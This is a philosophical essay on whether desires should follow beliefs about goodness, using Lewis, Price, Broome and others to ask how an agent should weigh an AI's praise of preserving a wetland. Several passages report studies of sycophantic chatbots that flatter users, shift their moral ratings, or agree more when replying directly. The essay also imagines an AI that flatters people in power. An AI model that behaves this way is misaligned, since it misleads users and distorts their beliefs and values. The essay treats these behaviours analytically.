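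Even a perfect Bayesian can make this mistake, because conditioning uses whatever likelihoods the agent already assigns. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a reasoner who shares a hypothesis with a chatbot, receives examples chosen to fit it, and treats them as independent evidence. The reasoner grows steadily more confident but gets no closer to the truth. In the wetland example, an agent that assumes a ratio of 4 and counts three flattering replies as independent reaches odds of 64 to 1 and a V(A) of about 9.8. If it knew the true ratio, its V(A) would still be 3.

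Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people trying to discover a rule about number sequences. Of those who saw random examples of the rule, 29.5% found it, compared with 5.9% of those who worked with an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot. An experimenter can check an answer about a number rule, but an error about what is good may be harder to notice because people seldom get such clear evidence that they are wrong.

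An AI that always contradicts its users is no more informative than one that always agrees. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale and then discuss some of them with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. Ratings that began high fell from about 7.5 to 7.0, and ratings that began low rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Both changes persisted among the 47 people who returned two weeks later.

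Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, which could explain part of this. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out that explanation, but their control ratings do little to support this, because they started near the middle and had little room to move towards it. If the effect is real, the participants changed their moral views in response to something whose direction their own first answer had determined. Such persuasion may work without being evidence, in which case conditioning may be the wrong way to describe it.

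### Deferring to an expert's estimates

Philosophers have studied how closely an agent should follow a reliable adviser mostly in the case of credences. Their simplest answer is a principle called Reflection, on which an agent who learns an expert's credences should adopt them. For example, an agent who learns that a trusted forecaster is 70% confident of rain should become 70% confident too.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues 2021) explains why this fails for experts who are unsure of their own expertise. Suppose there are two possible worlds, *a* and *b*. The expert's credence that *a* is actual is 0.7 in *a* and 0.4 in *b*. If you learn that its credence is 0.7, you can infer that you are in *a*, so you should be certain of *a*, not 70% confident. The expert could not infer this because it did not know which opinion was the expert one.

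Under New Reflection, a popular repair, you adopt the opinions that the expert would have if it learned that its own opinions are the expert ones. But this permits deference to a hopeless adviser. Suppose there are two possible worlds, and the expert has credence 0.2 in whichever one is actual. You can work out which world is actual from the expert's opinion, and so can the expert once it learns that its opinion is the expert one. The two of you then agree, so New Reflection is satisfied. Yet you would lose every even-odds bet that you let this expert choose for you.

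Dorst and colleagues therefore start from decisions. You defer to an expert, in their view, if for any decision you would be at least as happy to let the expert's opinions settle it as to settle it by your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a principle about estimates, which they call Total Trust. For any quantity X and any threshold t,

your estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, is at least t.

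An estimate here is a credence-weighted average, like V, but X can be any quantity, such as the number of planets or the weight of a cow. So if you learn that the expert's estimate is at most t, your own should likewise become t or lower.

An agent can trust an expert's credence in each proposition and still expect to do worse by letting the expert decide. Dorst and colleagues give an example with three possible worlds, to which the agent assigns credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. A bet pays 29 in the first, −3 in the second and −13 in the third. The agent regards the expert's confidence in any proposition as a good guide to its truth, and the expert is sure to favour the bet. But the agent expects the bet to lose 0.26, so it would rather decide for itself. The same could happen with advice about value, since an agent might trust an AI about whether preservation is good but have no reason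 to trust it about how good or bad the outcomes would be.

Total Trust covers every quantity, so it also covers goodness, provided that goodness is a quantity with a fixed value in each world. Dorst and colleagues do not apply it to goodness themselves, but the application follows from their point that the principle extends to conditional estimates. Let G be how good each world is, and suppose that the agent's values follow G, so that V(A) is the agent's estimate of G given A. In the wetland example, G is the value column of the table. Let R be the proposition that the AI's estimate of G given A is at least 6.

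Define a quantity Y that equals G − 6 in worlds where the wetland is preserved and 0 in all others. The AI's estimate of Y is

(its credence in A) × (its estimate of G given A, minus 6).

As long as the AI does not rule out A, this is at least 0 exactly when R is true. Total Trust, applied to Y with a threshold of 0, then requires the agent's estimate of Y given R to be at least 0. That estimate has the same form:

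C(A given R) × [V(A ∧ R) − 6] ≥ 0.

Dividing by C(A given R), which is positive, gives V(A ∧ R) ≥ 6. This is how desirable the agent finds A after learning R, so V_new(A) ≥ 6. The same argument works for any number. An agent that totally trusts the AI's estimates of goodness will therefore, by conditioning alone, come to assign A a desirability at least as high as the minimum the AI reports.

The agent need not trust the AI about everything. As Dorst and colleagues remark, you may defer to a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out your bananas. The derivation uses only quantities like Y, which concern how good the preserved wetland would be. Further learning can end the trust without breaking the link between belief and desire. If a surveyor gives the agent information the AI lacks, the AI's estimate may no longer be a good guide, but V(A) will still be the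 agent's estimate of G given A.

Two of the assumptions are substantial. The first is that the agent and the AI are estimating the same G. If "good" in the AI's statement meant only "good by this AI's standards", the estimate would be of a different quantity. The second is that the agent's values, unlike the developer's, follow G at all. A theory of desire has to explain why the agent's values should do so.

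Total Trust is about the AI's estimates, but in practice the agent hears only its statements. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared the positions seven models took when evaluating posts independently with those they took when replying to a user, and found the replies more agreeable or more non-committal. So a model's estimates might deserve trust even if its statements do not. If the agent knows the AI will report at least 6 to anyone fond of wetlands, it should keep V(A) at 3 when it hears the report.

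### Taking moral views on trust

Many philosophers think there is something wrong with adopting a moral view on someone's word, even if the speaker is reliable. Wodak (2021), in *Approving on the Basis of Moral and Aesthetic Testimony*, describes Sarah McGrath's observation that it seems fine to learn from a legal expert what you owe the tax authorities, but odd to learn from a moral expert what you owe distant strangers. One common explanation, defended by Alison Hills, is that a person who accepts a moral verdict on trust does not understand why it is true.

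Others, including Julia Markovits and Paulina Sliwa, suspect that the oddness comes more from controversy. People disagree much more about what we owe distant strangers than about what we owe in tax. This makes it harder to tell who is an expert, so the difficulty is in establishing a likelihood ratio. The same difficulty arises in the studies of language models, where there is no answer key and researchers must score moral verdicts against forum votes or other verdicts.

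The complaint about understanding applies even if the adviser is undoubtedly reliable. An agent that knows only that the AI called preservation good cannot say whether a smaller wetland without rare birds is also worth preserving. It may also be unable to explain its choice to the people who wanted to use the land. These losses are better reasons to ask the AI for its grounds than to ignore what it said. The agent cares how good the outcome is, and its evidence now supports a value of 7.2. If it kept acting as though the value were 3, it would expect to make worse choices without gaining any understanding.

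Even if testimony can justify a belief about value, it may not justify the corresponding desire. Wodak observes that both sides in this debate usually agree that testimony cannot justify *approving* of something. If that is right and desire is like approval, value deference fails the transfer test, because the agent may become more confident that preservation is good but ought not to want it more. Errol Lord and Daniel Whiting support the restriction by comparing a person who approves of an artwork after studying it with one who approves because somebody called it beautiful. The second person seems to have no reason to approve.

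Wodak thinks this is the wrong comparison, because testimony may give you a reason even if acquaintance gives you a better one. To isolate what testimony contributes, we should hold everything else fixed. Suppose a reliable friend tells you that a song is beautiful, and tells someone else only that it is a song. You seem to have more reason to approve of it than the other person does, so your friend's calling it beautiful must have given you some reason. You would have had less reason if your friend had been less reliable. The same goes for moral cases, such as hearing from a reliable witness that somebody did something wrong.

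These reasons need not be weak, either. The speaker could be extremely reliable and could call the song sublime. People often reasonably approve of songs they have heard only once, while distracted. Wodak argues that if such slight acquaintance can justify approval, so can the word of an excellent judge.

The argument may seem to prove too much, since it is reasonable to laugh at a good joke but not at a bare report that somebody told one. Wodak replies that his method depends on our intuitions about each pair of cases, and that being told a joke was funny does not seem to give you more reason to laugh than being told that somebody said something. This is a fair reply, but it leaves the argument only as strong as those intuitions, and it will not persuade someone who thinks approval is more like laughter.

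Value deference requires less than Wodak defends. By approval he means an attitude with a characteristic warm feeling, which he explicitly distinguishes from a purely desire-like state. Jeffrey's V measures only news value and requires no such feeling. If a friend with excellent taste tells you that a film is superb, you have a good reason to want to see it, even though you may not be able to admire it yet. That reason should be stronger the more reliable the friend is, as in Wodak's cases and in the wetland example, where likelihood ratios of 4, 2 and 1 give V(A) values of 7.2, 5.3 and 3.

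## Price and Broome: desire as conditional belief and as expected goodness

Perhaps desire follows a conditional belief: how confident the agent is that preserving the wetland is good, on the supposition that the wetland is preserved. Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, answered Lewis's first paper within a year. According to Campbell, he showed that Lewis's argument from updating cannot refute the equation

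V(A) = C(Å given A),

which Lewis later called Desire as Conditional Belief.

A variant of Lewis's "A or Å" example shows how this equation differs from the original. Suppose an AI flatters people in power. If the council has decided to preserve the wetland, the AI praises preservation whatever its merits. If the council has decided against it, the AI praises preservation only if it would have been good. The AI therefore praises preservation exactly when "A or Å" is true, so an agent that knows how the AI works and hears its praise learns only that proposition. As with the colleague's remark, C(Å) rises to 2/3 while C(Å given A) and V(A) stay at 1/2. The latter two should not change, because the AI would have praised a decision to preserve the wetland whether or not it was good.

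The match between desire and conditional belief does not depend on this choice of evidence. In the simple version of the example, worlds where the wetland is preserved are worth 1 if preserving it is good and 0 if it is not. When the agent learns any proposition E that leaves A possible,

V_new(A) = V(A ∧ E)

= [1 × C(A ∧ Å ∧ E) + 0 × C(A ∧ ¬Å ∧ E)] / C(A ∧ E)

= C(Å given A ∧ E)

= C_new(Å given A).

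Both sides of the equation are now averages over the worlds where A is true, so evidence that changes one changes the other by the same amount. In Lewis's original equation, one side is an average over those worlds and the other is a credence calculated over all worlds.

Uncertain evidence is not a problem either. In the blurred survey example, C(Å) was a linear function of the agent's credence x in the rare bird, while V(A) was a fraction with C_new(A) as its denominator. C(Å given A) is a fraction with the same denominator. If the survey's outcome determines how likely preservation is to be good, whether or not the wetland is preserved, then C(Å given A) at x = 0.5 is 0.3125 / 0.5 = 0.625, which is the value of V(A) that Desire-as-Belief could not accommodate.

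### One standard of goodness for every agent

The proof above assumed that worlds where A is true have only two values, 1 and 0. Price's equation leaves no other option. Suppose, to keep the algebra short, that there are finitely many worlds and the agent gives each some credence. Let w be the proposition that one particular world is actual, and apply the equation to it:

V(w) = C(ẘ given w),

where ẘ is the proposition that w's being actual is good. That proposition is either true or false at the world in question. If it is true there, the conditional credence is 1, and if it is false, the conditional credence is 0. So every world has a value of 1 or 0.

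Which of the two it has depends only on the halo function, and Lewis's formulation fixes the halo function for all agents. Let G be the set of worlds with value 1. Jeffrey's averaging rule then gives the desirability of any proposition A:

V(A) = (sum of V(w) × C(w given A) over all worlds w) = C(G given A).

Lewis called this thesis Desire by Necessity. A single proposition G, roughly that the world is a good one, replaces the separate halo propositions. An agent desires A to the extent that A would be evidence for G.

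The result restricts what "A is good" can mean. C(Å given A) and C(G given A) must be equal whatever the agent's credences, so among the worlds where A is true, Å and G must be true at exactly the same ones. In a world where the wetland is preserved and the town's only clinic closes, both the preservation and the closure are therefore good if the world belongs to G, and neither is good if it doesn't. People don't ordinarily use "good" this way. An anti-Humean who started with beliefs about whether particular things are good ends up with beliefs about whether whole worlds are good.

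Lewis objected to Desire by Necessity for a different reason. He allowed that it was a simple and unproblematic version of anti-Humeanism and did not try to refute it, but Campbell quotes him as saying it is "not the right form of anti-Humeanism". Campbell reconstructs his reasoning by separating two Humean claims. The first is that an agent's beliefs do not determine its desires. The second is that two rational agents with the same prior credences and the same evidence can still value different things. Strong anti-Humeans deny both claims, and weak ones deny only the first. Lewis thought weak anti-Humeanism was the serious rival, but Desire by Necessity is the strong kind, because it requires every rational agent to measure outcomes against the same G.

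Lewis's complaint is less damaging than it sounds. Two agents who share G can still disagree about the wetland, because they can have different credences about whether a world with the wetland would be good. They cannot disagree if all their credences are the same, but this is also true under Desire-as-Belief if the halo function is the same for everyone, because V(A) = C(Å) then implies that agents with the same credences have the same desires. The complaint therefore gives an anti-Humean no reason to prefer the original equation to Price's.

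Campbell notices this puzzle and resolves it by taking Lewis's halo function to vary from agent to agent, which makes the order of the quantifiers matter. Strong anti-Humeanism is the claim that there is a proposition G such that every rational agent values A to degree C(G given A), so the same standard applies to everyone. Campbell thinks Price could answer Lewis by adopting the weaker claim that for every rational agent, there is a proposition G such that the agent values A to degree C(G given A), which allows G to differ between agents.

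This is doubtful as a reading of Lewis, because his thesis, as Hájek and Pettit stress, fixes the halo function for all agents. It works better as a proposal, because for V(A) = C(G given A) to still hold after an agent conditions on new evidence, G has to stay the same for that agent but doesn't have to be the same for different agents.

### Why "A is good" cannot do the job alone

Campbell also tries to use a conditional belief to rescue Desire-as-Belief itself. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially good that a good state of affairs obtains, so a rational agent is certain of H's halo proposition and, by Desire-as-Belief, V(H) = 1. By the same reasoning V(¬H) = 0. Campbell combines these values with Jeffrey's averaging rule and Invariance to derive V(A) = C(H given A). Since Desire-as-Belief also equates V(A) with C(Å), it follows that

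C(Å) = C(H given A).

Campbell infers that the credence in Å was already a conditional credence. If so, learning A should not change it, and Lewis begged the question by treating A and Å as independent propositions whose probabilities can vary separately.

The derivation is correct, but it is bad news for the thesis that Campbell wants to save. In his work on conditionals, Lewis had shown that no proposition can have a credence that always equals a given conditional credence, except in trivial cases. The proof is short enough to adapt here. Suppose that C(Å) = C(H given A) holds for an agent now and would still hold if it learned H or learned ¬H, and that the agent thinks A could be true with or without H. Then

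C(Å) = C(Å given H) × C(H) + C(Å given ¬H) × C(¬H)

= C(H given A ∧ H) × C(H) + C(H given A ∧ ¬H) × C(¬H)

= 1 × C(H) + 0 × C(¬H)

= C(H).

So C(H given A) = C(H), which means that A is no evidence for or against a good state of affairs. Since V(A) = C(H given A) and the tautology's desirability is C(H), the agent regards the news that A is true as neither better nor worse than no news. This holds for every such A, so the agent is indifferent to all of them.

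Campbell anticipates an appeal to this result and replies that it would be a different argument from the one Lewis gave against Desire-as-Belief, and that philosophers dispute Lewis's work on conditionals. Both points are fair, but the first does little for Desire-as-Belief if another of Lewis's proofs refutes it. The disputes also leave Campbell with a dilemma. If Å is an ordinary proposition, the agent can condition on H and on ¬H, and the four lines above apply. Otherwise, C(Å) is only a way of writing C(H given A), and Campbell has abandoned Lewis's equation for one like Price's.

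### Ann, Bob and the trouble with two levels

Price's equation inherits a defect from Lewis's because both treat goodness as all or nothing. In *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that you are sailing with two dear friends, Ann and Bob, when both fall overboard and will drown unless someone intervenes. You are nearly certain that Ann's survival would be good, and just as certain about Bob's. You also find it about twice as desirable that both survive as that only one does. Desire-as-Belief then implies that you should be about twice as confident in the goodness of both surviving as in the goodness of Ann surviving. That is impossible, because you are already nearly certain about Ann and no credence can exceed 1.

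A defender of the equation could insist that you ought to be less certain that Ann's survival would be good, with a credence of at most 1/2. But if six friends fall overboard, and the survival of all six is six times as desirable as the survival of one, your credence that it would be good to save any particular friend can be at most 1/6, and this limit falls further as the number of friends overboard grows.

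The defender might instead deny that saving both friends is so much better than saving one. If your credence is 0.9 that saving Ann would be good and 0.95 that saving both would be, the equation makes saving both only about 5% more desirable. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that someone who had already pulled one friend from the water would still take considerable risks to reach the other. Someone might care so little about the second rescue in special circumstances, such as Ann and Bob hating each other, but rationality can hardly require this of everyone.

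A more technical objection is that "twice as desirable" means nothing, because desirability has no natural zero. This is true of Jeffrey's theory in general, but Desire-as-Belief fixes the scale, with 0 for what is certainly bad and 1 for what is certainly good. If it is certainly bad for both friends to drown, then saving both is twice as desirable as saving only Ann if you are indifferent between saving only Ann for certain and taking an even chance of saving both or neither. That attitude is surely permissible.

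Bradley and Stefánsson direct the example at equations with an unconditional C(Å), but it also works against Price's version, since a conditional credence cannot exceed 1 either. The problem is plain under Desire by Necessity, which requires a world where Ann survives and Bob drowns to be worth either 1, as good as a world where both survive, or 0, as bad as one where neither does.

The wetland example has the same problem. To fit its second version onto a scale from 0 to 1, we can add 4 to every value and divide by 14, so that the best outcome, worth 10, becomes 1 and the worst, worth −4, becomes 0. V(A) starts at (3 + 4)/14 = 0.5 and rises to (7.2 + 4)/14 = 0.8 once the AI has praised preservation, so Price's equation gives the right result for A. But not preserving the wetland, which is worth 5, becomes 9/14, or about 0.64, and no single world can have that value if goodness is all or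 nothing. The agent would have to be 64% confident that losing the wetland leaves a good world and 36% confident that it leaves a bad one, although it is certain that the outcome would be middling. Someone who was really 64% confident could be persuaded to raise that to 90% or lower it to 10%, whereas this agent has nothing more to learn about how good losing the wetland would be.

### Broome's repair

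Broome avoids the problem by dividing worlds into as many levels of goodness as anyone needs. Let G₁ be the proposition that the world is good to degree g₁, G₂ that it is good to degree g₂, and so on, so that exactly one of these propositions is true. Desire-as-Expectation is the thesis that, for every A and every rational agent,

V(A) = g₁ × C(G₁ given A) + g₂ × C(G₂ given A) + …

On this view, an agent desires A to the degree that it expects the world to be good if A is true. Desire by Necessity is the special case with only two levels of goodness, 1 and 0. *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* treats this view and Desire by Necessity as a single thesis, and proves that it can hold together with three further conditions only in trivial cases.

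Treating desire as expected goodness resolves the case of Ann and Bob. Suppose a world is good to degree 0, 1 or 2 according to how many of them survive, and Bob has a 10% chance of surviving whether or not Ann does. Then the desirability of Ann's survival is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, and the desirability of both surviving is 2, which is nearly twice as much. You can be completely certain that it would be good for Ann to survive and still desire both surviving more, because that certainty no longer gives her survival the maximum desirability.

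Broome's formula closely resembles Jeffrey's, and *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* derives one from the other. Jeffrey's rule lets us calculate V(A) by dividing the worlds in any way we like, so divide them by goodness:

V(A) = V(A ∧ G₁) × C(G₁ given A) + V(A ∧ G₂) × C(G₂ given A) + …

If the agent values each world at its degree of goodness, every world in G₁ has value g₁. The average value of any collection of these worlds is also g₁, so V(A ∧ G₁) = g₁. Making the same substitution for the other levels turns Jeffrey's formula into Broome's.

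This also shows why conditioning cannot break the thesis. After the agent learns E, its new desirability for A is V(A ∧ E), and applying Broome's formula to A ∧ E gives

V_new(A) = g₁ × C(G₁ given A ∧ E) + g₂ × C(G₂ given A ∧ E) + …

The credences on the right-hand side are the agent's new credences in each level given A, so the formula still holds after the agent learns E. If E is A itself, nothing on the right-hand side changes, so the thesis implies Invariance as long as the levels stay fixed. Because Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance, they let the worlds that make up each level shift as the agent learns.

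Lewis's own version with many degrees of goodness, which his proof also refuted, averages the degrees of goodness that A might have, weighted by unconditional credences. In Broome's version, the agent supposes that A is true and averages the goodness of worlds, weighted by credences given A. Bradley and Stefánsson report that Broome warned against treating the two as the same, although "A is good to degree 10" sounds like "the world is good to degree 10, if A is true". Treating them as the same would require a proposition whose credence always equals a conditional credence, which Lewis's result about conditionals rules out.

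### What Humeans and anti-Humeans can agree on

Broome thought anti-Humeans should prefer his thesis to the one Lewis offered them. Anti-Humeans want to claim that we sometimes act without any desires except those that result from beliefs alone. That claim is about where desires come from, so it does not require any desire to be identical to a belief or to match one in strength. If an agent's beliefs determine how good each world is, then by Desire-as-Expectation they also determine what it desires, which is all the anti-Humean needs.

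Broome argued that Humeans can accept the same equation because it leaves open what they and their opponents disagree about. In a passage quoted in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, he says this is "what ultimately determines the goodness of a world". A Humean thinks that people's desires determine it, and an anti-Humean denies this. Bradley and Stefánsson add that a subjectivist could take the levels to measure how far the world satisfies the agent's own desires. The thesis would then be that we should desire a thing to the degree that we expect it to satisfy us.

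Broome's case for neutrality is convincing, but neutrality makes the thesis weak. The developer in the earlier example does not care whether preservation is good. If the developer's own desires determine how good a world is, then all the worlds with the wetland are at level 3 and all the rest are at level 5, so the developer satisfies Desire-as-Expectation. So does anyone else who follows Jeffrey's theory, since we can always sort worlds into levels by how much the agent values them.

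The thesis is a substantive requirement only when something other than the agent's present valuation of worlds fixes the levels of goodness. An objectivist can hold that the developer has misjudged the goodness of the worlds where preservation is good, and a subjectivist can hold that the developer would value those worlds more highly on reflection. Either claim would be a reason to call the developer's desires mistaken, but that reason comes from a theory of goodness, not from Broome's equation.

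### The AI's word under both equations

On Price's equation, the AI's praise for the wetland raises C(Å given A) from 0.5 to 0.8, and V(A) rises with it. On Broome's equation, the praise raises the agent's credence in the level worth 10, given that the wetland is preserved, from 0.5 to 0.8, and lowers its conditional credence in the level worth −4 from 0.5 to 0.2. V(A) therefore rises from 3 to 7.2, which reverses the agent's preference, as calculated earlier, without changing its value for any world. The right-hand column shows what happens if the praise comes instead from the AI that flatters the council.

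| | Before any praise | After T | After praise from the council's flatterer |
|---|---|---|---|
| C(Å) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| V(A) on Price's equation | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| V(A) on Broome's equation | 3 | 7.2 | 3 |
| V(¬A) on Broome's equation | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Both equations pass the tests of evidence, transfer and durability in this example, provided the evidence test is amended slightly to require that the AI's statement bear on whether preservation is good given that the wetland is preserved. The flatterer's praise raises C(Å), so it counts as evidence under the original test, but it does not change C(Å given A) and so rightly produces no new desire.

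The equations come apart when advice concerns how good or bad things might be. Suppose a more cautious AI reports that preservation will very probably turn out well but could flood the town downstream. The agent, which had always given a flood some small credence, ends up 90% confident that preservation is worth 10 and 10% confident that it is worth −60. On Broome's equation,

V(A) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−60) = 3,

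so the agent should still prefer to lose the wetland. If Å is simply true when preservation turns out well and false when it does not, Price's equation gives 0.9, a stronger desire than the 0.8 that followed the first AI's praise. The agent is more confident than before that preservation is good and has less reason to want it. An agent that takes advice about serious risks therefore needs Broome's levels, and an adviser that reports only whether something is good leaves out information that the agent needs.

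The earlier argument from Total Trust assumed Broome's equation when it took V(A) to be the agent's estimate of goodness given A. That argument required the agent and the AI to be estimating the same quantity. Desire by Necessity guarantees this, provided that the AI uses "good" for the one standard that all rational agents share. Lewis disliked the idea of such a shared standard, but it helps anyone who wants to defer to the AI. If each agent has its own standard, as Campbell proposes and Broome's Humean allows, the listener must also consider whose standard the AI is using.

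The effect of that doubt is easy to calculate, although the calculation is not from the literature. Let q be the agent's credence that the AI is judging by the agent's own standard. If it is, the AI is as reliable as before. If it is not, suppose that the AI's verdict has nothing to do with the agent's standard and is equally likely to go either way. The probability that the AI praises preservation is then

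0.8q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.3q

if preservation is good by the agent's standard, and 0.5 − 0.3q if it is not. These sum to 1 and the agent began undecided, so its credence in Å after the praise is 0.5 + 0.3q. Its desirability for preservation is

V(A) = 14 × (0.5 + 0.3q) − 4 = 3 + 4.2q.

With q = 1 this is 7.2, as before, and with q = 0 it is 3. The agent switches to preferring preservation only if q is above 2/4.2, or about 0.48. An agent who thinks the AI probably doesn't share its standard should therefore usually keep its old preference, however expert the AI is by the AI's own standard.

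## Goodness that depends on the agent's own attitudes

An agent may be unsure whose standard an AI is using when it calls something good. That uncertainty complicates deference, but it also suggests a way around Lewis's results. "A is good" might express different propositions for different agents, or for the same agent before and after learning something new. Lewis's proofs, which assume a fixed proposition, would then not apply. Hájek and Pettit call this the indexicality loophole, after indexicals, which are words such as "I" or "now" that refer to different things depending on who uses them and when. They argue that several well-known theories make "good" or "right" behave in a similar way.

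### Reversing the quantifiers

Lewis's thesis begins with a single halo function and applies it to every agent. Hájek and Pettit reverse the order:

for every rational agent with credences C and desirabilities V, and for every proposition A, there is a proposition Å such that V(A) = C(Å).

Since C and V now come first, Å can depend on them. When an agent learns something, its C and V change, and its Å may change too. Campbell proposed a less flexible standard, which can differ between agents but stays fixed as each agent learns. Bradley and Stefánsson also let the content of value propositions shift, but they do so because they reject Invariance.

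The colleague's remark that "A or Å" is true shows how the reversal blocks Lewis's proof. In the simple version of the wetland example, the remark raised C(Å) from 1/2 to 2/3 and left V(A) at 1/2. Hájek and Pettit picture the set of worlds that count as Å changing with the credences, so that the new set still has a credence of 1/2. They do not specify which worlds would enter or leave the set, but an example is easy to construct.

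Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin that has nothing to do with the wetland, and the agent has not seen the result. After the colleague's remark, the agent has credence 1/3 in each of A ∧ Å, A ∧ ¬Å and ¬A ∧ Å. Let the new halo proposition be true in all the A ∧ Å worlds, and in those ¬A ∧ Å worlds where the coin landed heads. Its credence is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, which equals V(A). Its credence given A is (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2, so Independence holds too. The old Å still has a credence of 2/3, but the thesis no longer applies to it.

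Without the coin, the agent would have only three possibilities, each with a credence of 1/3, and no combination of these credences adds up to 1/2. More generally, Hájek and Pettit notice that if an agent's credences take only finitely many values, as any human's plausibly do, some of its desires may have a strength that matches none of them. They suggest restricting the thesis to agents whose credences take every value from 0 to 1.

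The coin also illustrates Lewis's complaint that this victory is too easy, since we chose the new proposition only for its credence. Hájek and Pettit answer with Lewis's own remark that "a trivial truth is still a truth". They also complain that he came to demand more of the anti-Humean. In 1988 he set out to refute one sort of anti-Humean, but by 1996 he was suggesting that the real anti-Humean goal was an objective ethics.

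The complaint is fair, but it doesn't help an agent decide what to do with advice. If we can always find a suitable Å after the fact, the equation holds whatever the agent comes to desire, so the agent can't use it to decide what to desire. The loophole is useful only with a theory that specifies in advance which proposition Å is for each agent.

### Theories of "good" that fit the loophole

Hájek and Pettit look for such a theory among internalist accounts of value, on which a rational person who believes that something is good will also desire it. They aim only to show that Lewis's proofs do not refute these accounts, and they do not defend any of them.

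The simplest theory of this kind is one that the philosopher G. E. Moore called subjectivism and rejected. On this view, someone who says it is good that the wetland is preserved is stating that they approve of its preservation. James Dreier's speaker-relativism replaces approval with standards, so the speaker is stating that preservation accords with the relevant standards, which may simply be the speaker's own. On both theories, the same linguistic rule governs the sentence for everybody, but what the sentence states varies with the speaker, much as "I am hungry" is about John when John says it and about Mary when Mary does.

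Expressivists, whose view is more fashionable, hold that calling something good expresses approval of it. Hájek and Pettit argue that people who follow this convention will call a thing good when they believe that they approve of it, and that this is barely distinguishable from reporting their approval. Many expressivists would disagree, since they distinguish expressing an attitude from reporting it, as when a groan expresses pain without stating that anyone is in pain. But if "preservation is good" likewise states nothing, no proposition can serve as Å, and Desire-as-Belief cannot be formulated.

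Whether subjectivists escape Lewis's proofs depends on what counts as a single proposition. In his second paper, Lewis allowed that propositions might be "egocentric and tensed". "I now approve of preservation" could then be one proposition that John and Mary both believe, each about himself or herself. If Å is that proposition, it is the same for every agent, so the proofs apply, at least if we ignore the passage of time. They also apply if Å states that A would satisfy the desires that a particular agent has on a particular date. This is why *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* can count a subjectivist version of the thesis among those that Lewis's proofs refute, although Hájek and Pettit think that subjectivists can escape them.

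Blocking a disproof of the equation does not show that it is true, either. An agent that knows its own mind is certain whether it approves of preservation, so its credence that it approves is 1 or 0. But its desire for preservation can have any strength in between; for example, someone can be sure of having only a faint wish. Under the subjectivist's equation, V(A) can be 0.5 only if the agent is exactly 50% confident that it approves. Hájek and Pettit assume that internalists will supply a match between credence and strength of desire, but subjectivism gives no obvious reason to expect one.

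### How people can disagree about what is good

The loophole has a precedent in the debate about Lewis's earlier result on conditionals. Bas van Fraassen replied that the content of a conditional such as "if A, then B" might vary with the speaker's credences. Lewis objected, in a passage Hájek and Pettit quote: "Else how are disagreements about a conditional possible, or changes of mind?"

The same objection applies to "good". Suppose a resident says that preserving the wetland is good, and a developer says that it is not. If each is only reporting an attitude, both statements can be true, and the developer has not denied anything the resident said. The same problem arises when an agent changes its mind. If it thought on Monday that preservation was not good, and thinks on Tuesday that it is, it would ordinarily say that its earlier belief was wrong. But on this view, the earlier belief was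 only that it did not approve at the time, which may well have been true.

Hájek and Pettit do not think this objection is decisive. They imagine speakers who all assume that their minds work alike, so that if their attitudes differ, at least one of them must have had the wrong inputs or processed them badly. Similarly, two people might truthfully report readings of 18 and 22 degrees from two thermometers of the same make in the same room, but if they trust the design, they will conclude that one of the thermometers is faulty. The resident and the developer likewise have something to argue about, even though their statements are consistent.

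This explains why such people would keep talking, and may be enough for neighbours with similar upbringings. It is less convincing for a person and an AI, because the AI's attitudes, if it has any, came from a very different process.

### Whose attitudes does the AI's statement report?

When an AI tells an agent that preservation is good, an indexical "good" could depend on the attitudes of either the AI or the agent. If it depends on the AI's attitudes, T means that the AI approves of preservation, where "approval" can mean whatever feature of the system leads it to call things good.

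Even then, an AI does not always state its own views. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones. A sincere assertion is a first-person claim that something is true. A persuasive essay that a user has requested is performative, because both sides know that it need not reflect Claude's views. Claude may also answer within a framework that is clear from the context, such as explaining what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works. An AI could similarly call preservation "good" by the criteria of a conservation charity. The document does not prove that Claude behaves as Anthropic wants. Sincerity also does not settle what "good" means, since a subjectivist and an objectivist can both be sincere.

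Suppose the agent is confident that the AI was speaking sincerely and for itself. The agent's new desirability for preservation is V(A ∧ T), which depends on what the AI's approval indicates. If it indicates nothing that the agent cares about, V(A) stays at 3. If the AI mostly approves of wetlands that prevent floods, and the agent cares about floods, V(A) will rise. This is the indirect influence on desire that Hume allowed. The agent has learned about floods from a system that responds to them, as it could have from a water gauge.

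If "good" depends on the hearer's attitudes, T means that the agent approves of preservation. People do give advice of this kind, as when a friend says that you will love a film. But an agent that knows its own attitudes learns nothing about them from T. In the second version of the example, the agent initially prefers that the wetland not be preserved. If approving of preservation means preferring it to the alternative, the agent should conclude that the AI has misread its attitudes.

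On this interpretation, an AI that flatters all its users by calling good whatever they already approve of would also be perfectly accurate. Its praise of preservation is excellent evidence that the user approves of preservation, though it is no evidence about whether preservation is good independently of the user's attitudes.

The indexical thesis creates a further difficulty for conditioning. Let Å₀ be the agent's halo proposition before it hears the AI, and Å₁ its halo proposition afterwards. The thesis requires

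V(A) = C(Å₀) and V_new(A) = C_new(Å₁).

If T raises the agent's credence in Å₀ from 0.5 to 0.8, we can infer nothing from this about V_new(A), which has to match the credence in Å₁. If Å₁ states that the agent's new attitudes favour preservation, the agent has to know V_new(A) before it can tell whether Å₁ is true, so it cannot use its belief in Å₁ to work out how much to desire preservation. The earlier developer, whose desires do not respond to T, can also satisfy the indexical thesis, given a suitable choice of Å₁. The thesis therefore allows the AI's word to change what an agent wants, but does not explain why it should.

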